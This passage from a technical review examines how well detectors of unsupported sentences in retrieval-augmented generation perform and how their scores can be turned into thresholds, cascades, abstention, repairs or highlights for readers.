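No detector did very well on TRIVIA+. The six detectors in the main comparison had F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.52 for flagging everything, and ReDeEP, tested separately, reached only about 0.53. Scores were lower on long sources. The LLM judge scored 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.73 and 0.50. Errors are also less common in answers from long sources, which alone would lower the score for flagging everything from 0.57 to 0.43. The judge's decline may therefore reflect the lower error rate, but the fine-tuned model, whose training excluded the longest 16% of examples, was clearly worse at handling long sources.

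Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors by flipping 15% of the test labels at random. The judge's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.66 to 0.62, which moved the fine-tuned model from the weakest of the five detectors to narrowly the strongest. The fine-tuned model was still less accurate than the judge (61% against 66%, down from 73% and 75%), but its threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on whichever test labels were in use, including the wrong ones.

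### What a labelling rule has to settle

Many people would reject a rule that treats everything the source doesn't state as an error. Reading any text requires outside knowledge, and under this rule an annotator would have to flag "water" where the source has "H₂O". Readers also often want a summary to explain things the source doesn't, such as what a green jacket means. Annotation guidelines are therefore usually less strict. Those in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) accept information that an annotator can derive from the source, and those for TRIVIA+ accept paraphrase, arithmetic and reasonable inference.

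The difficulty is where to stop. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about specific people, events or dates. If an article mentions "Docter" and the answer calls him Pixar's Chief Creative Officer, the label is Not Mentioned. This is one of the clearer rules, but it still leaves gaps, as the ferry sentence about "Oslo, the capital of Norway" shows:

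| Benchmark | Treatment of "the capital of Norway" |
|---|---|
| RAGTruth | an error, with a mark that it may be true |
| FaithBench | benign |
| Ding and colleagues' benchmark | Out-Dependent |
| TRIVIA+ | unclear, since a capital is neither a general concept nor a person, event or date |

A complete rule would have to answer several other questions:

- **Certainty.** May "could" in the source become "did" in the output? Ding and colleagues' instructions to detectors allow a sentence to be weaker than the source but not stronger.
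- **Precision.** May 1,000.3 become 1,000? Seo and colleagues put about 10% of their ambiguous claims down to questions like this.
- **Quotations.** Ding and colleagues let a summary state a named person's claim as fact, but not an anonymous one.
- **Errors in the source.** Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, a sentence that repeats a well-known falsehood from the source is supported.
- **Several readings.** An annotator could accept a sentence if any reasonable reading is supported, or only if all are.

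Whether to allow outside knowledge depends on the use. Someone who checks replies about a subscription plan may reasonably forbid it, while an editor of news summaries might welcome it. The choice greatly affects the measured error rate. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, about 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate is 6% if these sentences are acceptable and 22% if they are not.

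## Can a score be turned into a usable decision?

A detector with a good AUROC still needs a threshold, and someone has to decide what happens to the sentences it flags. The best threshold depends on how common unsupported sentences are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Base rates

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, it flags 40 of those and 95 of the other 950, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. The same detector does much better or worse at other error rates:

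| Unsupported, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Errors left in unflagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |

The general rule is

correct flags / false alarms = (recall / false positive rate) × (unsupported / supported)

The middle row is close to current conditions, since Ding and colleagues found about 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful in summaries of difficult articles. As generators improve, the last factor shrinks and precision falls, even if the detector doesn't change. To reach 80% precision in the middle row at the same recall, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 1%.

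*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for spotting invented citations, gives a real example. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. By the rule above, this means GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a genuine one.

A fixed review budget removes the need to choose a threshold, but the risk still varies by task. In *RAGScope*, Liu and colleagues used a trained combination of word measures to send the riskiest 10% of RAGTruth responses to a reviewer and accept the safest half unread. In question answering, where 18% of responses were faulty, 47% of the reviewed responses and 7% of the accepted ones contained errors. In business descriptions, where 64% were faulty, the figures were 84% and 54%, which makes a policy that is tolerable for question answering useless here.

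### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that 30% of the sentences with a score of 0.3 are unsupported. AUROC doesn't measure this, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N items into bins by score:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share unsupported in bin b|

For example, suppose a detector gives 80 sentences a score of 0.10 and 20 sentences a score of 0.70, and that 5% of the first group and 50% of the second are unsupported. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Changing the two scores to 0.05 and 0.50 would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the AUROC.

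Ansari and Agrahari measured this on their planted errors. They turned perplexity into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. The resulting ECE averaged 0.072. A logistic regression that combined perplexity with embedding distance and two other measures of token probability reduced it to 0.035. The ranking didn't improve, with a mean AUROC of 0.867 for perplexity and 0.862 for the combination. Because the combination added three inputs, the result doesn't show how much of the reduction in ECE came from embedding distance.

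Better calibration didn't help with the clearest errors either. At thresholds with at least 95% precision, perplexity caught a median of 37% of the unsupported answers and the combination caught 30%.

Calibrated scores also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the answers in the calibration data are unsupported, and a score of 0.95 correctly indicates a 95% chance that an answer is unsupported, or odds of 19 to 1. If only 5% of the answers in actual use are unsupported, those odds are 19 times lower, and an answer with the same score has a 50% chance of being unsupported. Anyone who knows the new rate can correct the scores, but estimating it requires fresh labels.

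### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration, which Sinha used to fix recall at 95%, guarantees a rate instead of giving a probability for each item. This rate is an average, so a threshold could catch 99% of the errors in one kind of document and 80% in another. The guarantee also assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

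A new generator breaks that assumption. If its errors stay closer to the source than the old generator's did, they will get safer resemblance scores, and more of them will go undetected at the old threshold. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured a similar failure with sets of candidate answers, where the model's behaviour changed but the questions did not. The sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when a model worked alone, but only 74% of the time when it was also shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer.

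*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, November 2026) applies the method to evidence. For each claim, the system uses an NLI model to pick one set of passages that may support it and another that may contradict it. If the retrieved passages include real support, the first set contains at least one supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α. The second set has the same guarantee for contradiction.

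One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 and another gives 40,627. The system put one in each set. If both sets are empty, the system abstains. Otherwise, it bases its verdict on the stronger evidence.

With a target of 90%, the first set included real support for 92% of the claims in VitaminC, a collection built from conflicting Wikipedia revisions. On FEVER, another collection of claims, it did so for 83%, even though Jenkins and Cardei had recalibrated on FEVER. They attribute the shortfall to differences between Wikipedia pages. With FEVER's threshold, the figure on VitaminC fell to 78%.

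The guarantee covers whether the evidence is included, not whether the verdict is correct. To reach 90% on VitaminC, the system had to accept any passage with an entailment probability above about 8%, so the set was rarely empty and the system hardly ever abstained. In a small trial with real retrieval and this threshold, it abstained on none of the 142 claims for which the retrieved passages held no evidence either way. That trial was an odd test, because most of its claims were remarks about missing context. On FEVER, with a stricter threshold of about 60%, the system abstained on 73% of the claims without evidence.

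### Passing doubtful cases to a better judge

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks every claim and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. If the two checks cost c₁ and c₂ and a share e of the claims goes on to the judge, the average cost per claim is

c₁ + e × c₂

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general formula for a chain of any length.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, October 2026) tested a cascade in which Jev checks every claim and passes the doubtful ones to Astra. Jev cost $0.048 per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93. Passing 29.9% of the claims to Astra should therefore cost 0.048 + 0.299 × 8.93, or $2.72 per thousand. The paper gives a calculated cost of $2.92, probably because the doubtful claims came with longer documents.

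| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1 | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Ideal cascade that passes on exactly Jev's mistakes | 82.9 | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra, and 495 claims are too few to show any difference in accuracy between them. But the cascade accepts more unsupported claims than Astra does, and using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to pass on adds little. When Do Rosario and Atef passed on a random 31% of the claims instead, accuracy was 73.4 at a cost of $2.81. The cascade also costs 61 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.8 points (95% interval −3.4 to 4.9).

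A cascade needs a detector whose confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes. Jev's confidence does this with an AUROC of only 0.722, compared with 0.868 when its probability of support is used to separate supported from unsupported claims. Astra is also a weak second check on Jev. When the two disagreed, Astra was right on 34 claims and Jev on 41. Both were wrong on another 66, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

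Choosing the threshold on the test claims would have made the cascade look better, with an accuracy of 75.8 and a cost of $1.62. Because do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification and has an interest in cheap checks, their readiness to report these weaknesses counts in their favour.

Cascades have had mixed results elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one that cut the cost of judging by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. It also reports that cascades starting with Jev gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the second judge made the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this overlap in mistakes when models graded answers against written criteria.

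### Abstaining in a memory system

A system can also leave doubtful cases undecided. At its strictest setting, Jev alone decided only 35% of the claims, but it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them.

Parchiev and colleagues tried abstention in SimpleMem, which stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves them when a user asks a question. One check runs before the model answers and asks whether the retrieved memories are sufficient. The other runs afterwards and asks whether the answer agrees with them. If either check fails, the user gets no answer. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the results were:

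| Checks | Unfaithful, of answers given | Correct, of answers given | Questions unanswered | Correct answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 62.4% | 0% | 62 |
| Before answering | 17.6% | 72.5% | 21.2% | 57 |
| After answering | 12.1% | 68.8% | 20.0% | 55 |
| Both | 9.8% | 79.3% | 35.9% | 51 |

The last column follows from the two before it. For every 100 questions, the two checks together withheld about 24 wrong answers and 12 right ones. If leaving a question unanswered does neither good nor harm, the checks are worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true for medical advice, but perhaps not for film recommendations.

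The experiment was somewhat easier than real use. Parchiev and colleagues set the cut-off by ranking the test questions against one another, which a live system can't do because future questions aren't available yet. They also repeated the test on two other memory systems and had a separate model judge faithfulness. The check after answering cut the share of unfaithful answers from 35% to 23% on one system and from 33% to 22% on the other. On the first system, adding the check before answering raised the share from 23% to 29%, so a second filter doesn't always make the remaining answers more faithful.

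### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Withholding a whole answer discards its supported parts. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three ways to repair individual claims instead. To find claims to repair, a trained detector first flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. A program split the flagged responses into 7,926 claims, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters marked 3,014 of these as unsupported.

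One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim. Replacement swapped it for the source's own words, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." If a rewrite failed a second check, the program tried replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

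| Repair | Claims kept | Responses judged faulty by Qwen | Responses judged faulty by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most content. The Qwen judge also selected the claims to repair, which may be why it found larger improvements than the Llama judge. A third judge, Gemma, rated over 94% of the responses faulty under every condition. The study also has no control that deletes the same number of claims at random, so some of the improvement may come just from having less text that could contain errors.

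Keeping more text is not always better. In one restaurant description, replacement swapped an unsupported claim about the ambiance for the source's complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The study counts this as retained content.

Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 responses, yet the repairs changed 83.5% of these. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it changed. This happened because a model can rank claims well and still flag many supported ones at a given threshold. The Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.881 and caught 86% of the unsupported claims at the chosen threshold, but it also flagged 27% of the supported claims. Because supported claims far outnumbered unsupported ones, its precision was only 40%. That figure is probably too low, since RAGTruth's labels are missing some errors.

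### Filtering silently or showing the flags

The case for silent filtering is strongest when nobody will check the output. Parchiev and colleagues argue that errors compound in a memory system, and a program that acts on an answer can't use a highlighted sentence as a person would. Even a human reader may learn to ignore the flags if false alarms are frequent.

The main argument against silently deleting flagged claims is that a reader cannot notice a wrong deletion. If a filter removes "All 100 passengers on board fell ill", the reader no longer learns that anyone fell ill, although only the count was wrong. At a precision of 40%, a filter would delete more supported claims than unsupported ones. Silent deletion with such a detector is hard to justify when someone will read the text.

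Highlighting suspect sentences can help readers. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents. They saw a model's response, which sometimes contained planted errors, and could open the source. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlights and 84.4% with suspect sentences highlighted. Using separate colours for contradictions and additions raised this to 87.5%. Adding written explanations gave 86.9%, although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful.

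These flags were far more reliable than most. GPT-5 flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 supported ones, so 85% of its flags were correct. Kamei and colleagues later reversed the labels on half of a new set of tasks. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right on those tasks and 90.0% on the others. The two halves contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, but misleading highlights probably do some harm.

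What accompanies a flag also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that a model had extracted from news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person saw either the full article, three retrieved passages or a language model's explanation:

| Help provided | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per answer |
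|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | 33 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% | 25 |

The rates in the fourth column are calculated from the two columns before it and the 30% error rate. Explanations saved time but made people miss more than half of the wrong answers. The prompt had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more balanced explanation might mislead people less. Passages seem to be the better thing to show with a flag, though people judged lists and summaries somewhat more accurately with the full article.

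Flags can also mislead readers about unflagged text. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that people may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted part of a response. In the example with 50 unsupported sentences in 1,000, ten of the 50 would be unhighlighted.
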